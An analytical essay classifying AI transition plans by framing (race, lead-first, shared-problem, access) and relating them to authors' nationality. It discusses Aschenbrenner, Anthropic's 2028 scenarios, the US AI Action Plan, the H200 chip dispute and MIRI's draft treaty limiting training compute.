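# Authors' nationality and the geopolitical framing of AI transition plans

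## What a transition plan is and how its framing can be identified

A transition plan for advanced AI is a published proposal for how a country, a company or the world should get through the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and private individuals have all written such plans, most of them since 2024. Their authors disagree about both the remedies and the kind of problem that advanced AI poses. Many American plans describe its arrival as a contest in which democracies have to stay ahead of China. Proposals from Europe, China and the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) more often call for joint institutions or a share in the technology. An author's country may explain this difference in framing, but testing that requires a way to identify a plan's framing without first looking up where its author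 works.

A transition plan recommends a course of action, whereas a forecast predicts events. The AI Futures Project, an American group of forecasters, has published one of each. Its scenario *AI 2027* was a forecast. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes the group's later "Plan A" as a "wish list" and a road map, setting out the best course the group can come up with and what would happen if America took it. This definition also excludes much serious research. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Google DeepMind, investigate how AI might develop from human level to far beyond it, which is a question about the technology rather than a proposal about what anyone should do.

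Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* starts its list of criteria for a transition plan with building powerful AI safely and securely. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, names two prerequisites. People need an environment in which they keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and competing powers need a security arrangement stable enough to let anyone build that environment. Disagreements about framing are mostly about the security arrangement.

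### Why superintelligence might shift power between states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the gap may be as large as the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice.

Some people think the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and lays out its steps. First, AI systems become able to do AI research themselves. Until then, human researchers limit the pace of progress. Afterwards, the pace depends on how good the best available AI is at research, so whoever has the best AI also improves fastest and the gap keeps widening. The leader then uses its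 AI to build military power through missile defences that weaken a nuclear deterrent, cyberattacks that disable retaliation, drone swarms, and automated industry on a huge scale. The end point is a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority so large that its holder could disarm every rival easily or force them all to stop their AI programmes.

Holders of this view care about leads of a few months because the same lead produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Suppose two countries' AI follows the same path, with one country three months behind. If capability, however it is measured, doubles every year, the follower has about 84 per cent of the leader's capability. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the follower has only one eighth.

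The arithmetic holds only if the follower cannot copy the leader, which is one of several assumptions that critics dispute. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Amadori and colleagues note that the dominance doctrine also rests on a more basic assumption, that the builders can control what they have built. People who deny this expect humanity to lose control and probably to die out or lose its power for good, in which case it hardly matters which laboratory built it first. Others expect AI to take over much human work without changing the military balance.

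The doctrine can still matter even if it is wrong. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unfounded fear of a rival's decisive advantage might make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Why compute and export controls matter

Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Governments can control chips more easily than ideas or researchers because they can stop a shipment at a border. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them compare the chip supply chain to fissile material in nuclear control, as the physical input on which everything else depends. Governments restrict this input through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad.

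Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, argues that a lead in chips grows into a lead in AI, because more computing power allows more experiments and experiments yield better algorithms. The most advanced chips depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. By one analysis that the company cites, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent as much in 2027. *2028* says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through talent and partly through loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and stands to gain from stricter controls, but people with quite different aims also agree that chips are the ingredient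 a state can most easily withhold.

### Three tests and four framings

A reader can identify a plan's framing by asking what its authors would count as success, whom or what they name as the main danger, and which instrument they rely on.

A *race framing* presents the transition as a contest with a rival state. The main aim is to stay ahead of the rival, which is treated as the danger. The proposed policies are instruments of national power, such as subsidies, light regulation at home and export controls against the rival.

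A *lead-first plan* aims to gain an advantage over a rival and then negotiate from it, with the settlement counting as success. It is easily mistaken for the plan just described because both are motivated by fear of the same rival and use many of the same instruments. In the version Amadori and colleagues describe, a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then uses its position to press other states into a regime against the spread of dangerous AI.

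In a *shared-problem framing*, the transition is a danger or task common to all states. Developing advanced AI first gives no protection, because the feared outcome is a loss of control or a war that would affect everyone. The remedy is joint limits or joint institutions.

An *access framing* treats unequal access to AI, compute, skills and decision-making as the main problem. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national AI strategies, describes examples. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda presents itself as a continental hub. All the strategies in the sample treat AI first as a means of development, and risk generally comes second. When they address safety, they focus mainly on near-term risks. The strategies are not organised around the prospect of superintelligence, so a strict reading of the definition could exclude them,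 but this would also remove most of the evidence that some governments see a different problem.

Four invented proposals show how the tests sort plans.

| Invented proposal | Success | Main danger | Instrument | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Congress should fund data centres and clear away regulation so that America reaches superintelligence before China." | Arriving first | China | Subsidy and deregulation | Race |
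| "The democracies should use chip controls to build a two-year lead, then offer China a safety treaty." | A treaty on good terms | A China strong enough to refuse | Export controls, then talks | Lead-first |
| "Every state with large data centres should accept a ceiling on AI training and open its sites to inspectors." | No one loses control of AI | The technology itself | Joint limits | Shared-problem |
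| "A United Nations fund should build regional computing centres and give every member a vote on AI standards." | A share in use and in decisions | Exclusion | Funding and representation | Access |

Real plans are usually harder to classify than these examples. A fifth invented plan combines two framings: "Washington should ask Beijing to join a halt on superintelligence, which neither could control, and should tighten chip controls meanwhile in case the talks fail." The halt and the fear of losing control fit the shared-problem framing, while the chip controls and the worry that China might pull ahead fit the race framing. This is not a lead-first plan, because it proposes talks immediately and uses the controls as insurance, not to gain a lead that would bring China into negotiations. The dominant framing depends on what the author would give up. If Beijing agreed to the halt on condition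 that Washington lift the controls, an author motivated mainly by the shared danger would accept, and one motivated mainly by the rivalry would refuse. The sentence doesn't show which the author would choose, so the plan should be labelled "mixed".

A plan's policy instrument is the weakest test of its framing when used alone. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside. The chip restrictions serve common rules, though the member states that hold the chips would presumably write those rules. Joint institutions are similarly ambiguous, since they can exist to limit AI or to spread it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 after a Chinese initiative, should therefore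 be classified by its purposes, not its name. Middle powers, which have wealth or influence but no leading AI developers on the American or Chinese scale, can have reasons to want both kinds of institution.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, uses a simpler scheme that sorts most of the debate into two narratives. In one, AI is the danger and the remedy is to slow down through global collective action. In the other, China is the opponent and the remedy is to accelerate alone. The group can hardly imagine a less coherent position than seeking international limits on the pace of AI while denying China advanced chips. That criticism may be fair to some actors, but it doesn't apply to the lead-first plan, which would deny China chips in order to pressure it into an agreement.

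They may be wrong about how China would respond, though a wrong prediction is not a contradiction. Hatz summarises a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and others about the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The study's lesson for AI is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The episode also shows a limit of the tests, which classify a plan by what its authors propose, while its intended partners may classify it differently.

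The four framings also do not cover every view. The Internet Governance Project prefers a third narrative, in which AI is one part of a worldwide digital economy and develops under ordinary market constraints. People who hold this view see neither a contest between nations to win nor a special danger to pool efforts against.

### Why the word "race" is a poor test

Counting how often an author writes "race" would be much quicker than asking three questions. It would also give wrong answers in both directions.

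Anthropic objects to the word, because it "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". The company prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. Yet it asks the United States and its allies for measures that might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most advanced AI, and it argues that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when that lead is large. (The objection does not hold throughout, either: a few pages on, AI leadership is "in large part a race for compute".)

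Other authors put the word "race" in their titles to warn against racing, so counting the word would not separate advocates from critics. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing carries the risks of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI altogether. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the American senator Ted Cruz as an example of how politicians use the race to argue against regulation. When he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", Cruz called for the country to out-innovate China and spare developers European-style rules.

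Scholars' choice of terms also makes the count less reliable. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that "arms race" does not fit AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, and many of them write "technology race" instead. That phrase can equally mean the commercial rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rather than a race between states, and an author may deplore the commercial rivalry while favouring a national lead.

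### What "nationality" can mean

An author's nationality can mean their country of birth or citizenship, the country where their institution is based, or the country whose government they are trying to persuade. These are all the same country for many authors, but not for Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is among the best-known arguments for an American lead in AI.

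Aschenbrenner was born in Germany to two doctors, according to Fortune (2025), and entered Columbia University in New York at fifteen. He later worked at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024, and two months afterwards he published the essay and launched an investment firm. Situational Awareness LP's *SCHEDULE 13D/A* (2026), which the firm filed with the American securities regulator in August 2026, lists him as a German citizen and the firm as organised in Delaware, with an address in San Francisco. Fortune compares the essay's purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner described a similar aim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, when he spoke of the need to wake up people in the United States, the Western world and "the democratic coalition", and of a duty to "our country", meaning the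 United States.

Aschenbrenner is a German citizen who was born in Germany, but his institution and audience are American. Classifying authors by citizenship would count him, one of the leading advocates of American primacy, as European. Classifying them by national affiliation, the country where their institution is based, avoids this, provided birthplace and citizenship are also listed wherever they differ from it. Aschenbrenner's birthplace may be especially misleading because he told the podcast that he "really wanted out of Germany", and people who emigrate by choice are a poor sample of the country they left.

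Institutions can also be hard to assign to a single country. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and some researchers on the Leibo et al. paper also hold posts at universities in London and Australia.

The policy instrument a plan relies on often determines which government its author addresses. Only the United States and a few allies can withhold advanced chips, so a plan built on export controls has to address their governments, whatever the author's country. An author's citizenship can also determine which AI models they are allowed to use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Claude models and barred foreign nationals from using them, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the ban at the end of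 the month.

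## American plans for keeping democracies ahead of China

Americans who want their country to lead in AI see China as the rival but disagree about what a lead consists of. Aschenbrenner and the leadership of Anthropic want the United States and its allies to hold AI systems that China cannot match. Officials in the second Trump administration have put more weight on getting the rest of the world to use American chips and models. Both groups could support much the same policies until December 2025, when the government had to decide whether to sell China a powerful chip and the two views implied opposite decisions.

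### The argument for a democratic lead

The argument starts from compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, doubling roughly every six months. A country that cannot add chips at that pace falls behind even if its researchers are as good as anyone's. The Council's analysis rates China as level with or ahead of the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the only input through which America can hold China back.

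The next step in the dominance doctrine is a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research and the leader pulls further ahead. Everything later in the argument depends on this loop. Without it, a lead of a year or two in AI would be worth about as much as the same lead in any other important technology.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates how much such a lead would matter in a war. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 year technological advantage that he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The comparison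 depends on Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of progress, which he admits unknown frictions could slow.

Whoever leads is then supposed to set the rules, and Anthropic cares who leads mainly because of the risk of repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited how much they could repress. AI could do this work instead. Aschenbrenner fears that a regime with such tools might never fall. He defends democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so a society needs ways to notice and correct its mistakes. That is a reason to fear any permanent concentration of power, including an American one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this and wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement.

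For people who worry about losing control of AI, the most important claim is that a long lead leaves time for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagines that developers need to stop for six months, in the middle of very rapid progress, to make sure their systems are safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop. Anthropic similarly expects that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies will release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments will hesitate to restrain them.

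But a lead over China only makes caution possible. Someone still has to use it to slow down, and American companies would still be competing with each other. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a few months apart, each has the same reason to hurry as the country with a two-month lead that Aschenbrenner describes. Using a national lead for caution would therefore require domestic rules. Amodei proposes some, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he addressed the pace of development itself in essays later in 2026. The Trump administration, by contrast, promised in its July 2025 plan to remove regulation that hinders the industry.

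### Two versions from 2024

When *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought many Americans were complacent about China. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, a generation several years behind the best. He judged these chips only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China builds power capacity faster than anyone. China could steal the algorithms it lacked because American laboratories guarded them so badly. He welcomed export controls, but his most urgent demand was for security inside the laboratories.

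Aschenbrenner's plan is the plainest form of a lead-first plan, in which the United States offers China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea of an earlier treaty as fanciful, arguing that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

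The offer's weak point is its timing. It would come when America is visibly about to win, which is also when China has most reason to attack American data centres. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and wants America to make the offer partly to prevent such an attack. But he gives no reason why China should trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to break it without fear of the consequences.

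Amodei's version followed in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called for an "entente" of democracies. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes this as an informal coalition that works closely with private AI companies and gets clearly ahead by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking machines away from authoritarian governments. The coalition then offers those governments the benefits of AI to induce them to stop competing. Aschenbrenner was willing to leave the Chinese government alone, but the summary interprets Amodei's plan as having the larger aim of making China democratic.

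### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper on the strategy describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. The best American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese firms sell theirs only to a small group of autocracies. Countries want to join the leading side, which gives it a larger market and more say over the rules. The United States can use its position to press China on AI governance and trade.

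The other version results from keeping the controls as they are or loosening them. In it, Chinese models trail American models by only a few months, and Chinese companies and security services adopt them faster than Americans do. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips meet its domestic demand. Chinese military hackers have got further into most countries' critical infrastructure.

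In this second world, the United States has lost its advantage even though American models are still slightly better. Anthropic therefore divides the competition into four fronts. The first is *intelligence*, or who has the most capable models, which Anthropic considers the most important. *Domestic adoption* is how well a country uses AI in its own economy and government, and *global distribution* is whose chips and models the rest of the world depends on. *Resilience* is the ability to stay politically stable while AI changes the economy, but Anthropic names this front without discussing it further.

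The target of a 12-to-24-month lead is ambitious, since Anthropic puts the present lead at "at least several months". A lead that small is somewhat hard to explain if compute largely decides capability, because America has many times more compute than China.

Anthropic attributes China's progress in AI partly to leaks in American export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The law does not prevent this because it covers chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic attributes much of the rest of China's progress to distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones.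 It asks for more enforcement funding, an end to offshore access to restricted chips, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and a law that makes this kind of distillation clearly illegal.

A less convenient explanation is that a follower can do well with much less compute because good ideas spread and software improves. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) lists better software among three weaknesses of export controls, along with China's own chip industry and the resentment of countries that Washington places in lower tiers of access. If this is right, plugging the leaks will widen the gap by less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic replies that better algorithms depend on compute, and it points to Chinese executives who say they are short of compute because of export controls. Their testimony carries some weight, though people who want to buy chips have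 a motive to stress how badly they need them.

The size of the American advantage in compute depends on what one counts. Anthropic quotes figures from the Council on Foreign Relations that put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double the Council's central estimate. The central estimate puts Huawei below 3 per cent in 2026 and at 1 per cent in 2027. Both versions compare only Huawei and Nvidia, which leaves out Google's chips and those of Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

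Anthropic also cites a study estimating that America's AI sector as a whole would have about eleven times as much compute as China's if Washington tightened its restrictions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates an advantage of 21 to 49 times for chips made in 2026, assuming none reach China by sale or smuggling. The range is wide because Nvidia's newest chips run much faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, finds only a threefold advantage at the end of 2025.

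| Source | Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Computing power that Nvidia and Huawei produce in 2026, with high output at Huawei | About 25 to 1 |
| Study that Anthropic cites | Compute available to each country's AI sector, with tighter restrictions | About 11 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | AI compute from chips made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
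| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 | About 3 to 1 |

CSIS counts 14.3 million chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, weighting them equally, but notes that the gap in computing power is larger. In testimony from June 2026, Feith rated Nvidia's leading chips five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Multiplying the two ratios gives the United States 15 to 24 times China's computing power, close to the other estimates, but this calculation is crude because many of the chips in China are made by Nvidia. All four estimates put the United States ahead, but none shows how much capability the extra compute adds, which is the point in dispute.

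Anthropic also argues that China would be a less careful leader. In 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. The American government's testing centre found that, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence of weak protection against misuse, but poor evidence on whether a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

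Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. This objection fits the paper's hopeful scenario, in which the contest continues, but the paper's framing is still close to that of a race. Talks with Beijing would be welcome, but the scenario counts as a success even if Beijing never signs anything, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan would be incomplete without a settlement. The American lead is also still growing in the hopeful scenario, so no one is giving it up to allow a pause.

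### A coalition that others could join

A month later, Amodei published a broader plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Most of the essay concerns domestic policy on safety testing, jobs, medical research and civil liberties. The last of its five subjects is geopolitics, where Amodei makes his boldest claims. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

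The proposal is a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another, spread the economic benefits and help each other through employment crises. Amodei supports two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step on the supply chain. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists both among several measures meant to preserve America's advantage over foreign competitors.

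The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join." It is designed to make staying outside increasingly disadvantageous. The essay is closer to a lead-first plan than the paper on 2028 is, because the coalition would use its advantage to draw others into a common set of rules. But members must reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of practising in Xinjiang, so Beijing could join only by changing how it rules. If it refused, the coalition would try to contain and outcompete it.

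When Amodei wrote the essay, American policy was to treat AI as an instrument of trade policy and spread American technology around the world. He opens this part of the essay by rejecting that approach. He thinks AI is more like nuclear weapons, and perhaps even more consequential.

### The administration's plan to spread American technology

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", unreservedly presents AI as a race. It opens with a statement in which President Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. In their signed introduction, Marco Rubio and the presidential advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks call the document a "roadmap to victory".

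Under the Action Plan, groups of companies assemble complete packages of American chips, models, applications and technical standards, and government agencies help sell and finance them abroad. The packages are available to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". The rationale is that if the United States doesn't meet the demand, those countries will buy from its rivals and come to depend on them. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) set up the programme on the day the plan came out. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, explained how to measure success: "the metric is market share." He suggested tracking how much text the world's AI models process and whose technology processes it, but conceded that nobody can easily count the Chinese part.

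This was a change from the last weeks of the Biden administration, which had proposed rules on access to advanced chips for countries all over the world. According to CNAS (2025), this angered allies and partners. Trump withdrew the rules, but experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* doubted that his plan would please those countries much more. One of them, Kenton Thibaut, observed that it treats partners largely as customers, or as obstacles to bring into line.

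This approach treats AI as an industry. *Running a Race Looking Backwards* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain power from a new technology more by using it across the whole economy than by inventing it first. If AI is like electricity in this way, customers and habits matter more than a few months' lead in the best model. Ding's argument does not settle what to do about China, however, because Chinese companies also need chips to put AI to work. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe the Action Plan as a set of short- and medium-term steps, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner write about a later and stranger period. Mazarr and Agachi also find that the United States has given little thought to a full national strategy.

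The two camps still agreed on much in 2025. The Action Plan calls for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. It proposes using features built into chips to check their location, new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs on allies that sell China goods America will not sell it. Anthropic supports the export programme. Sacks said in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, that the leading American chips should not go to China. He objected to excessive limits on selling them to other countries.

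### The dispute over selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which the company still could not sell there. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it was more than six times as powerful as the best chip China could legally buy until then, and Huawei planned nothing better before the end of 2027. The American government would take 25 per cent of the sales through a tariff.

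Sacks defended the decision as a way to beat China. He had told Bloomberg in October, in *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025), that he considered himself a "China hawk" and wanted the United States to win. In remarks reproduced by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he said that selling good but "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei. When a Chinese company buys from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei has less money and fewer customers to help it improve.

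Six days before the announcement, Anthropic's head of national security had urged a Senate subcommittee to oppose this sale. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) wanted American technology to spread everywhere else but thought that "America should not power China's AI stack." He was thinking of the contest over mobile networks, in which, by his account, foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese firms were strong enough to drive them out of other markets with subsidies. Both he and Sacks wanted an American lead, but Sacks focused on the customers American firms would lose to Huawei, while Chhabra focused on the computing power China would gain.

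The argument depends on whether American chips sold to China replace Chinese chips or add to them. The Institute for Progress expects them to add to the supply, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and will sell everything it makes whatever Nvidia does. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Huawei through purchasing rules. The Council models exports of three million H200s in 2026, equal to about 9 per cent of Nvidia's output of computing power. Huawei's own production, on the generous assumption, equals 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Exports on that scale would more than triple the new compute reaching China from the two companies. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the case that American chips add to China's supply looks stronger.

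Other writers thought the choice less stark. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* reported that few people expected American technology to become the standard in China, but judged that even the worst outcome would not be catastrophic. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes limited sales. Washington would match the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself and cap their number, to hold the American advantage at a fixed ratio. That would suit someone who wants a lead of a certain size rather than someone who believes every extra month counts.

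The outcome matched neither side's predictions. Within days Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips to protect Huawei, and Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that he was no longer sure the approach would work. American officials were not the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control office, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

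The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after Beijing began to license imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

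So Huawei did not lose its market, and Chinese laboratories did not get millions of chips. This counts more against Sacks's theory, which depended on Beijing letting its companies buy the chips and so sacrificing the firm it was trying to build up. But the critics were also wrong about China's earlier refusal of weaker American chips, which the Council's analysis had called "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. China was then offered a better chip and held back for another eight months. One might expect a government convinced that compute would soon decide the balance of power to take all the chips it could get, although whether Beijing is aiming for superintelligence at all is a separate question.

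### What nuclear history recommends

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both compare AI with nuclear weapons, and Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, uses the comparison to argue against them. Writing for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo a few days after Amodei's essay appeared, Ryan welcomes its proposals for domestic regulation. But he argues that the nuclear age produced institutions as well as alliances, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency included both rivals and friends. In his view, Amodei invokes the scale of the nuclear danger but leaves out the institutions that people built to deal with it.

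Ryan's case is mostly practical. An engineered disease or an out-of-control AI system would cross the coalition's borders wherever it began. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, which may well be in states the members don't trust. Governments are also more likely to keep rules they helped write. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor defences against cyberattack. He would begin with a United Nations process on how to verify what AI developers are doing, and eventually give a body wider than any one coalition the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

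Ryan concedes that verification might fail. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected it in 2001. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that inspection will work for AI, where the dangerous object may be a file that someone can copy.

Defenders of the coalition have a reply to this objection, most of which Aschenbrenner wrote two years earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He reads the same history differently. The United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement. On this reading, the lead came first and the broad institution grew out of it, much as Amodei's coalition would grow.

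Aschenbrenner also argues that an AI treaty between evenly matched rivals would not last. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a state that cheated on the treaty might win outright before anyone noticed.

The history supports this reply only in part. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb. It later helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by which time it had thousands of nuclear weapons. America's lead over most countries made the treaty easier to enforce, but its main rival agreed to the treaty after America's lead over it had shrunk. The coalition's defenders can answer that the Soviet Union took four years to build its own bomb, while a country cut off from advanced chips might never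 catch up in AI. That would give the leader more to bargain with, but it would also give the country left behind more reason to act before the lead became permanent.

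## American plans for limits agreed with China

Some Americans have written plans that depend on Chinese cooperation. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

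The authors argue that a country would achieve little by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world, and they think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress everyone else. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the plan and accept it.

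### The MIRI draft agreement

An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit other states that are powerful or have particular influence over AI development.

The main rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Under the draft, nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs the coalition's approval and supervision, and smaller projects need neither.

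This limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations respectively. People could still use such models. The authors chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

A fixed ceiling would also restrain developers less as their methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what took 27 × 10²⁴ at the start. The larger figure is nearly seven times the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the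 computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The agreement therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

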